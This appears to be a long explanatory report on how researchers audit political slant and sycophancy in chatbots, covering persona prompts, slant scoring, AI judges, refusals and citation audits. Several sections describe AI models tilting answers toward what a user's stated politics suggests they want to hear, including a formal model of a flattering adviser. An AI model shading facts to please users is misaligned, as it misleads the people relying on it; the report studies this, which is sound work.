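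Matched personas also ask identical questions, but real conservatives and liberals may ask about the same subject in different ways. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined men and women who asked GPT-5.2 about investing. Two thirds of the gender gap in the recommended share of equities came from differences in the prompts they wrote, and the remaining third came from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. A political audit with identical questions measures only the equivalent of the label effect.

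### When rewording looks like politics

A persona cue changes the wording of a prompt, and almost any change in wording can alter an answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer almost as often, in 14.1%. When the team applied this comparison to an earlier study of treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

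A persona audit that measures noise by asking an identical question twice will therefore underestimate it. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as much text. This noise affects slant scores less than a simple count of changed answers, because shifts to the left and right can cancel out. The paraphrase comparison did find a clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies, where the changes had a consistent direction.

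But random changes do not always cancel out. Heckman and Siegelman showed that hiring tests can find a gap between two groups even if nobody discriminates and both groups are equally able on average. Suppose employers interview anyone whose apparent ability passes a threshold, and the matched qualifications put every applicant one point below it. The unmatched qualities have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other, values taken from an illustration in Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). About 16% of the less varied group and 25% of the more varied group pass the threshold. If the matched qualifications instead put everyone one point above the threshold, the less varied group does better, with 84% passing compared with 75%.

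The same can happen when a chatbot has to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option. Suppose it picks the right-wing one 16% of the time with no cue, and adding any personal sentence makes its choices more erratic, which raises that share to 25%. The share of right-wing choices minus the share of left-wing ones then rises from -0.68 to -0.50 for both personas. The auditor records D_R = 0.18, D_L = -0.18 and an asymmetry of 0.36, even though the chatbot has ignored the user's politics.

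In this case the gap between the two personas is zero, which should make the auditor suspicious. A control with a nonpolitical sentence of the same length would reveal the error. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used such controls, including neutral text about as long as its personas.

### When adapting to the user is good service

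A shift in the answer isn't necessarily a fault, even if it is measured perfectly. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that some researchers study such adaptation as sycophancy, while others call it steerability and test whether models can do it when asked. Whether it is a fault depends partly on what changes in the answer when, for example, a liberal and a conservative both ask about raising the minimum wage.

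A change in tone is the easiest to defend. The chatbot might use words more familiar to each person, or illustrate the same point with a shop owner for one and a cleaner for the other. A friendly tone can still do some harm by making a weak argument more persuasive.

Factual questions are the clearest case where a chatbot's answer should not depend on the user's party. An estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, for example, should be the same for both users. But equal treatment does not require the chatbot to agree with both users equally often. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) explains that confirming a correct claim is helpful, and that only checking the claim against the truth can distinguish this from sycophancy. If one user says something true and the other says something false, a good answer will agree with the first and correct the second. An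 audit that scores only slant could mistake this for bias.

Recommendations depend on values as well as facts. A voter who wants lower taxes and one who wants higher benefits should get different answers about which party suits them, and the Japanese study shows that models respond strongly to such preferences. A party label is a weaker basis for advice. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates labels from stated opinions because a model given only a label has to infer the user's opinions from a stereotype. A Republican who supports a higher minimum wage would then get advice based on views they don't hold.

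Stated values don't justify every shift, either. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, counts a model as sycophantic if it takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances.

The dispute is hardest to settle when the answers differ only in emphasis. The liberal's answer might begin with higher pay and the conservative's with the cost to small businesses, even if everything in both is true. A defender can say that each answer begins with what the user cares about, and a critic can reply that neither user learns why anyone disagrees. *AI Pandering* criticises such adaptation as reinforcing "epistemic fragmentation", in which people no longer share a common picture of events. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) proposes a compromise in which models recognise the user's views but also introduce other perspectives when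 appropriate.

Defenders of tailored answers can also reasonably argue that if a chatbot's default answers lean left, giving everyone the same answer gives conservatives a left-leaning account of every issue. Critics can respond that the developer should correct the default instead of telling each side what it likes to hear. That is a better remedy for facts and emphasis, but it doesn't help with recommendations, where no single answer suits everyone.

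### An adviser that also wants to please

Egorov and Sonin (2026) model political advice from an AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They assume that the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests, and that the AI's objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. The AI then has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe, and to make the advice less responsive to the facts.

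A formula much simpler than their model illustrates the result:

m = aθ + tb

Here m is the message, θ is the truth, b is what the user would like to believe, a is how strongly the message responds to the truth, and t is the tilt. An honest adviser has a = 1 and t = 0. Suppose instead that a = 0.5 and t = 0.3, and that a new tariff has done slightly more good than harm, so θ = 0.2. A supporter of the tariff (b = 1) gets a message of 0.4, while an opponent (b = -1) gets -0.2.

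In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who take these messages at face value mistake political accommodation for information, and their beliefs polarise. In the example, they end up disagreeing about whether the tariff worked. Sophisticated users know about the tilt, so they subtract it, get 0.1 on both sides, and divide by 0.5 to recover the true value of 0.2. But if the message also contains a random error of 0.1, dividing by 0.5 doubles the error to 0.2. Sophisticated users therefore avoid the political distortion but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

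Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. More sophisticated users interpret advice better, but their sophistication can make the advice itself worse.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice from a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised on average. The sycophancy still pushed towards polarisation, but the useful information in the advice probably outweighed it. Only 6 of 249 experts had predicted this combination. The result is consistent with the model's account of tilt, because a sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one but still better than no adviser.

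In the model, political distortion is mildest when people already believe what they would like to believe, and it has the greatest consequences when their beliefs and preferences diverge. A label such as "conservative Republican" suggests both a wish that Republican policies will work and a belief that they do. If Egorov and Sonin are right, audits that use ordinary partisan personas are testing a case in which the distortion is relatively mild.

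Varying a persona's preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how strongly an AI's advice responds to the facts, even when researchers cannot change the facts. For example, an auditor could include one persona who says "I want the tariffs to succeed, but I think they're failing", and another who says "I want them to fail, but I think they're working".

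## Ways of scoring political slant in a written answer

An auditor has to convert a chatbot's written answers into slant scores before calculating a baseline lean or an asymmetry, and the choice of scoring method can change the result. In October 2025, OpenAI rated its GPT-5 models as close to objective on most political questions. In June 2026, a newspaper test found that a newer OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers.

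### Questionnaires with fixed answers

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, has 62 statements on politics, economics and culture. Respondents mark how strongly they agree or disagree with each, with no neutral option, and the quiz places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). Brookings gave the quiz to the seven chatbots in its study. The quiz is quick and cheap to run, but its statements are not evenly balanced between the two sides.

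Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most earlier studies had forced the model to pick one of the options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't told to choose, and different answers again when they could reply in their own words. The answers also depended on how the researchers worded the instruction and the statements.

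Researchers still use political quizzes with fixed answer options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that these options miss much of what a model would write, but argues that they allow consistent comparisons at a large scale. It cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several different questionnaires.

Even when questionnaires agree with one another, a model may take a different side on an actual decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with Swiss politics. On a 75-question policy questionnaire, 66 models agreed less with members of parliament the further right those members were (a correlation of -0.77). Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referenda, in four languages. The left lean did not carry over to these votes. Two of the models voted no on 83–94%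 of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which suggests a bias toward the status quo. If most proposals on a ballot came from the left, an auditor could mistake that bias for a right-wing lean.

Another approach compares a model's answers with those of real voters. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built to compare models with public opinion polls. A comparison of this kind needs a distance between two sets of answers. If the options have a natural order, a common choice is

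distance = Σ |F_model(i) - F_group(i)|

where F(i) is the share of answers that fall in the first i options. Suppose a poll asks whether gun laws should be stricter, stay the same or be looser, and a researcher puts the question to a model 100 times. The model picks "stricter" 70 times and one of the first two options 90 times. Among Democrats, the shares are 80% and 95%. The distance is therefore 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. With d_D as the distance to Democrats and d_R as the distance to Republicans, (d_D - d_R)/(d_D + d_R) gives a slant score from -1 to +1. All the figures in this table are invented.

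| Who answers | Stricter | Same | Looser | d_D | d_R | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0 | 0.80 | -1 |
| Republicans | 25% | 45% | 30% | 0.80 | 0 | +1 |
| Model in the example | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.65 | -0.63 |
| Model that always picks "stricter" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 1.05 | -0.62 |
| Model that picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.75 | 0.12 | +0.73 |

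The two left-leaning models get nearly the same score, although one resembles a typical group of Democrats and the other always answers "stricter". The model that picks at random looks strongly Republican because Republicans in this poll are divided. An auditor should therefore publish the distances as well as the score, and check how random answers would score.

### What readers perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge written answers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head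 to head without knowing which model had written them, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its model Grok as unbiased, had the second largest. Average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

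In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that the order changed in a further round with the major models available in late summer 2025. Readers now rated Grok as the most left-leaning and saw a noticeable left lean in every model except Google's Gemini. Democratic readers saw a left slant in three of the five models.

Readers of all parties also rated unslanted answers highest for quality, well above answers that favoured their own side. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers perceived less slant and trusted the answers more. This is some evidence that people don't simply want a chatbot to agree with them, but the participants were rating answers to a researcher's questions. They might react differently to a chatbot that contradicted something they had just said.

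Hall acknowledges that readers may find a factually correct answer biased and a false one neutral. For example, a chatbot asked whether an election was stolen could earn a neutral rating by treating a false claim as an open question. The researchers chose questions that depend on values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, partly to avoid this problem.

The score also depends on who rates the answer. If Republicans score an answer at -0.4 and Democrats at -0.1, a panel with equal numbers of each gives -0.25, while one with two Democrats for every Republican gives -0.2. In a persona audit, the same mix of raters should therefore score every persona's answers. If Republicans rated only the conservative persona's answers and Democrats only the liberal persona's, the difference between the raters would lower the measured accommodation by 0.3.

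### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

Paying thousands of raters is expensive, so the *Washington Post* used a simpler method when it repeated the questions on newer models. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that the newspaper asked each model for answers of at most 30 words, with no personalisation. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

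OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek's model was close behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Gab's conservative chatbot Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

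One simple method scores an answer -1 if it presents only the left's side, +1 if it presents only the right's, and 0 if it presents both. On this scale, GPT-5.5 scores close to -0.8 and Gemini scores within 0.07 of zero. The method is transparent, but it counts an answer as balanced even if it gives five arguments for one side and a single clause for the other.

The 30-word limit is the main point of dispute. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the newspaper that the test does not reflect ordinary use and that Claude usually has more room for context. The earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used the same instructions but allowed longer answers, which may be one reason DeepSeek looked nearly neutral there. Yet Gemini fit both sides into 30 words almost every time, so the limit doesn't force a model to pick a side, though it does show which arguments a model keeps when it has to drop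 some.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The *Post* had asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But it sent its questions through an API with its own system prompt, so it tested the models under those instructions rather than the consumer apps.

### Matching the request instead of the user

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to make the best case for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. If the first answer is a detailed essay and the second a few grudging bullet points, the chatbot favours one side even if neither contains a false statement. This design uses matched requests from an anonymous user.

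Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests the company's own models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, graded every pair on whether both answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether an answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

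Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Anthropic used a system prompt to ask the Claude models for balance on political subjects, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic notes that such prompts can change the scores noticeably, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the missing instructions.

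Newer versions of all these models have since been released. According to Hall, Anthropic reported the same three measures for Claude Opus 4.5, its next large model. In a post ahead of the 2026 midterms, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and rigour, which is nearly how its test defines even-handedness. A high score therefore shows that the training achieved its aim, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of slant that neither the training nor the test covers.

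OpenAI varied the phrasing of its questions as well as their side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies for five faults:

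- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance,
- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to,
- refusing without a valid reason.

The result is a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. These results predate GPT-5.5, so they don't directly contradict the *Post*'s.

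The OpenAI score doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that leans left on half the topics and right by the same amount on the other half gets the same score as one that always leans left. OpenAI's best-known figure, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If, say, 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

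Neither company's test keeps the question the same while changing who asks it. The Anthropic test scores a chatbot only on whether it treats paired requests similarly. A chatbot could earn a perfect score by writing equally good essays for both parties, and still tell a declared Republican that tax cuts work and a declared Democrat that they don't. It could also earn that score while leaning left when answering open questions.

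OpenAI's charged questions reveal something about the user's politics, and its grader penalises a model for amplifying them. But the question changes along with the user's apparent politics. On immigration, for example, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border. Good answers to these would differ even if the model had no information about either user. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of the user's politics, an auditor could have a declared liberal and a declared conservative each make both requests.

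### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers for slant. It can read thousands of answers in an afternoon, but how well it agrees with people depends heavily on what they are scoring. The *Post* used a small OpenAI model to sort its repeated answers into left, right or both. The model matched the reporter's choice in 98% of cases, though finding an argument in a 30-word text is easy.

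Judging how far an answer leans is harder. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, three volunteers from the researchers' own lab rated 100 answers on a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the average scores of three AI judges. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.73. The researchers chose answers from the part of their study where the AI judges agreed least with one another, so agreement may be better elsewhere. Some of the gap must also come from using so few volunteers, all from one lab. A correlation of this size is good enough to detect a difference between large groups of answers, but not to decide whether a single answer is slanted.

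AI judges agree with one another more often than people do, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The six models' average score for even-handedness was about 90%. Two graders who each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On that assumption, 92% agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 85% is barely better than chance.

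Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. The even-handedness scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. If that correlation is based on just the six models, its confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.98.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. The graders had the same instructions but judged fairness differently, and averaging their scores would not settle which standard is right.

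Hall objects to companies using their own models as graders at all. If training has given a model a political slant, the model may fail to detect the same slant in an answer. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer also found that language models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the American public. The public would also find it hard to trust even an accurate grader if it belonged to the company being tested.

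Some evidence suggests that AI judges have a political lean of their own. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones.

The effect of a judge's scoring error on a matched-persona audit depends on the form of the error. If a judge scores every answer 0.2 too far left, the measured baseline lean is wrong by 0.2, but accommodation and asymmetry are unaffected because they are differences between scores. A judge that underrates only right-leaning answers distorts those measures too. For example, suppose a chatbot's true scores are -0.4 for liberals, 0 with no cue and +0.4 for conservatives. If the judge halves every right-leaning score, the answers to conservatives score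 +0.2. Measured accommodation is then 0.4 for liberals and 0.2 for conservatives, so the auditor reports an asymmetry of -0.2 when the true asymmetry is 0.

An auditor can look for such errors by giving the judge passages that people from both parties have already rated, including strongly right-wing ones. A judge that scores every passage 0.2 too far left can still correlate perfectly with the human ratings, so a high correlation doesn't rule out these errors.

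Hiding the names of the parties being discussed also helps. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, had its judges rescore some answers with the countries' names masked, which changed the scores only slightly. The study used Claude as a judge and tested no other Anthropic model, so Claude never graded a model from its own family. Two people who had not seen the judges' scores separately rated 50 pairs of answers and agreed reasonably well with the main judge.

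That result concerns countries, and American party labels might affect a judge more strongly. In a persona audit, the judge should see the answer without the user's statement of politics. Otherwise it may score an answer as conservative because the user is conservative. The answer can also reveal the user's politics, for example by beginning "Since you value limited government", so the auditor could have some answers scored both with and without such phrases. Removing them from every answer would be a mistake, because they may be part of the accommodation the audit is meant to measure.

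### Omissions, refusals and sources

A single failure rate can combine very different problems. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or sources, and the combined rate doesn't separate the two.

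Omissions are easy to miss because every sentence in a one-sided answer may be true. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on grounds of fairness and the value of life but did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Auditors can measure omissions by listing the main arguments before the test, say five for each side, and counting how many appear. An answer with four of the left's arguments and one of the right's would score (1 - 4)/5 = -0.6. The choice of arguments can itself introduce bias, so people from both parties should agree on the list.

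Refusals can look like accommodation. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions for a user who gives no cue, scoring -0.6 on five and 0 on the other five, for an average of -0.3. For a user with a conservative persona, it refuses the five questions on which it scored -0.6 and answers the rest exactly as before. The average of its answers rises to 0, and the auditor records an accommodation of 0.3 although no answer has changed. Counting each refusal as 0 gives the same false result. Comparing only the questions that the chatbot answered for both users gives the correct shift of 0, and the five refusals belong in a separate column.

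NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had a similar problem when it tested chatbots on false claims. It counted both false answers and refusals as failures. The combined failure rate fell from 49% to 35% in the year to August 2025 because the chatbots stopped refusing, even though they gave false answers more often.

Sources also need their own score, partly because a reliable source can still be slanted. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with web search were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but that the mix leaned left.

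In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of how chatbots cite partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results. NewsGuard's analysts picked 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and put election prompts involving them to seven chatbots. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the figures are not estimates for election questions in general.

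Each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in seven (29.2%). Claude cited them in 12 (50%), which is too close to ChatGPT's 17 to rule out chance.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect how much each side published, as it may on TikTok. An auditor could test this by dividing each side's citations by the number of relevant articles it had published. If the left-leaning sites had published three times as many, a politically neutral search engine could produce roughly the gap that NewsGuard found.

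## Stating the user's politics in a single prompt

The simplest test of accommodation is to send a model the same question several times in stateless queries, changing only one line about the person asking. Researchers have done this since 2023, and in nearly every experiment the answers moved towards the stated politics. This may be because the model accommodates the asker, or because it treats the line as an instruction to answer as such a person would.

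### From ChatGPT-3.5 to the 2024 election

For *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (2023), Lazovich put the user's party into the system prompt of ChatGPT-3.5, then asked about nine presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 news outlets. Each question was asked 100 times for a Democrat and 100 times for a Republican, and a second program rated how positive the answers were. Descriptions of senators were warmer when the user belonged to the same party. The facts mentioned also changed. The warmest description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his two impeachments, while the harshest, written for a Democrat, included them. These two were the extremes of 200 answers, so the descriptions usually differed less.

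*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties. The researchers then repeated the quiz with a few lines about a party's leader in parliament added to the prompt. In one version the user was the politician ("I am Friedrich Merz"), and in the other the model had to play the politician ("You are Friedrich Merz"). The two versions shifted the answers by similar amounts, although the researchers had expected the second to shift them more. For ChatGPT-3.5, agreement with the politician's party rose by 8.9 percentage points in the first version and 8.6 in the second, averaged over six politicians.

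Batzner and colleagues preferred to call these shifts personalisation, because sycophancy implies an intention to flatter that such a test can't detect. Their result complicates later studies, since a model may respond to a description of the user much as it responds to an instruction to role-play that person.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with more than 12,000 prompts. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 versions, most of them nearly every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. One version was the plain question. Others began with a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", or asked for a different format, such as a concise answer.

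To compare two answers, the researchers converted each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

distance = 1 - (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The six models in this part of the analysis all reacted to identity lines, Gemini 1.0 Pro the most and GPT-4 generally the least. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to the user's party than to other traits, and slightly more to "I am a Democrat" than to "I am a Republican".

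The distance between two texts shows how much they differ, but not whether either is slanted or in which political direction. For example, when Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about health care as a political issue, its answer to a Democrat mentioned progressive support for Medicare for All, while its answer to a Republican listed Republican plans for health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits.

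This method also picks up noise, because the answers varied from day to day even at settings meant to make them repeatable. Questions about election procedures, where the user's identity should hardly matter, provided a rough noise floor. For most models, answers about the candidates and the election's consequences differed by more than that floor.

### How one line moved six models

Törnberg and Schimmel did measure direction. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used 62 questions from the Political Compass Test, 25 from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,556 from Pew's opinion polls. Each model first answered all 1,643 questions with no cue, then answered 587 of them again under each of six conditions. Those 587 were all the questions from both quizzes and the 500 poll questions that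 divide the parties most. The two rounds produced 30,990 answers.

Every model leaned left on all three sets when given no cue. For the 500 divisive poll questions, the researchers checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' responses in Pew's polls.

| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| No cue | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the no-cue figure |
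| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The university researcher line is a control. It had little effect, so adding a sentence before the question does not by itself explain the large shift for conservatives.

Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the answers moved, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The conservative line brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans on average, while the progressive line brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats. They report this as an eightfold difference, but the ratio is unstable because the smaller number is close to zero. When they ran the main conditions three more times and averaged all four runs, the progressive line no longer brought answers closer to Democrats. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, it moved the answers slightly away from them.

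The difference between the two lines was much more stable. It was 0.159 in the first run and 0.150 over four runs, measured by distance from Democrats. All six models also showed the difference in a further run with the randomness setting at zero. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the asymmetry, although "eight times" describes its size poorly.

The Political Compass Test showed the same pattern, but its statements are unbalanced. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, agreeing means siding with the right on 36 of the 62 statements and with the left on 20. The other six are not political. A model that answered "agree" to everything would score (36 - 20)/62, or +0.26, on a scale from -2 (left) to +2 (right). The six models scored between -1.23 and -0.42 with no cue, so the imbalance can't explain their left lean and may make it look smaller.

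The imbalance could distort a comparison of personas, though. If any mention of politics made a model half a point more agreeable on every statement, its score would move right by about 0.13 for both personas, adding 0.26 to the asymmetry. Most of the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found for conservatives were much larger than 0.13. GPT-5, for example, went from -1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o moved least among the models with reported scores, from -1.12 to -0.50, and was the only one of the six to stay left of centre.

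Newer models respond to stated politics too. *Framing the Narrative*, a preregistered study from September 2026, placed 2,700 invented biographies before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The answers for liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. The study left out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

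Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this bluntly, and audits of real accounts have found far smaller effects.

### How much of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, 70–77% of the answers were already closer to Democrats when the prompt gave no political cue. The progressive line could therefore raise that share by at most 23 to 30 points, while the conservative line could lower it by as much as 70 to 77.

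Judging roughly by the midpoint of each range, the progressive line raised the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to the maximum. The conservative line lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero. The two shifts were almost equal as fractions of the room available. A chatbot that started on the left and moved the same fraction of the way towards every user would produce this pattern.

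The distance scale makes accommodation to progressives look smaller than it is. A model picks one option, while Democratic voters split between several, so even the best single answer stays some distance from theirs. An answer further left than the typical Democrat's can also count as a move away from Democrats.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to play 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to hardline, and to answer a 70-item quiz ten times in each role. The assigned role explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in answers on social values, while differences between models explained less than 3%. The researchers note that the role's share is high partly because they chose roles from across the political spectrum.

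Bućan and colleagues distinguish how far a model moves from how close it gets to its target. Suppose a model starts at -0.4 and scores -0.8 in a left-wing role and +0.6 in a right-wing one, with the extremes at -1 and +1. It moves 0.4 to the left and 1.0 to the right, but ends up 0.2 from the left extreme and 0.4 from the right one. It therefore seems to play conservatives more readily by the first measure, but progressives better by the second. They conclude that such differences come from off-centre baselines rather than greater obedience in one direction. Answers can therefore move further one way than the other even when a model is only following instructions and there is no user to please.

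A left-leaning baseline doesn't explain every asymmetry, however. *Framing the Narrative* also varied the wording of questions, such as "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants", and added assumptions that favoured one side. Compared with neutral survey questions, these changes moved answers by 0.74 points towards the side that liberal biographies also favoured, and by only 0.23 points the other way. If limited room on the left were the only cause, the larger shift should have been to the right. Loaded questions may work differently from party labels, since a model can agree with an assumption in the question without inferring anything about the asker.

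### The asker a model assumes

Törnberg and Schimmel propose that the left lean itself is partly accommodation to the researcher whom models usually imagine behind an unmarked survey question.

To test this, they took the 30 most partisan poll questions and asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear", before asking for its own answer. With no cue about the asker's politics, the models picked the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic option's share rose to 87% when the asker was progressive and fell to 19% when the asker was conservative. By this measure, the asker the models assume by default is much closer to a progressive than to a conservative.

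This result has another possible explanation. If training leads a model to treat the Democratic option as correct, the model may also predict that a neutral asker wants to hear the correct answer. It would then name the Democratic option without inferring anything about the asker's politics.

A separate test supports this alternative. When Törnberg and Schimmel had models describe the likely asker, the descriptions averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), where 4 is the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel accurately call this imagined researcher slightly left of centre, but so small a lean hardly explains why the models expect such an asker to want the Democratic answer three quarters of the time.

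They also replaced the unmarked asker with three people who have no stated politics. On the same 30 questions, an "ordinary American" moved answers 0.035 away from Democrats, a retiree moved them 0.032 away, and a student doing civics homework made almost no difference. The conservative Republican moved answers by 0.469. If the models lean left mainly to please an imagined academic, describing the asker as a retiree should have removed much more of the lean.

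That comparison is not decisive, because the retiree and the ordinary American were both answering a survey. The questions were also still multiple-choice, which the models cited as a clue in 91% of their descriptions of the unmarked asker. A model could still have assumed that a pollster would read the answer. The control with a university researcher is also ambiguous, because it should have little effect whether the model already assumes a researcher or ignores the asker unless politics comes up.

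The evidence therefore shows that models have expectations about an unmarked asker. It doesn't show that these expectations cause much of the left lean.

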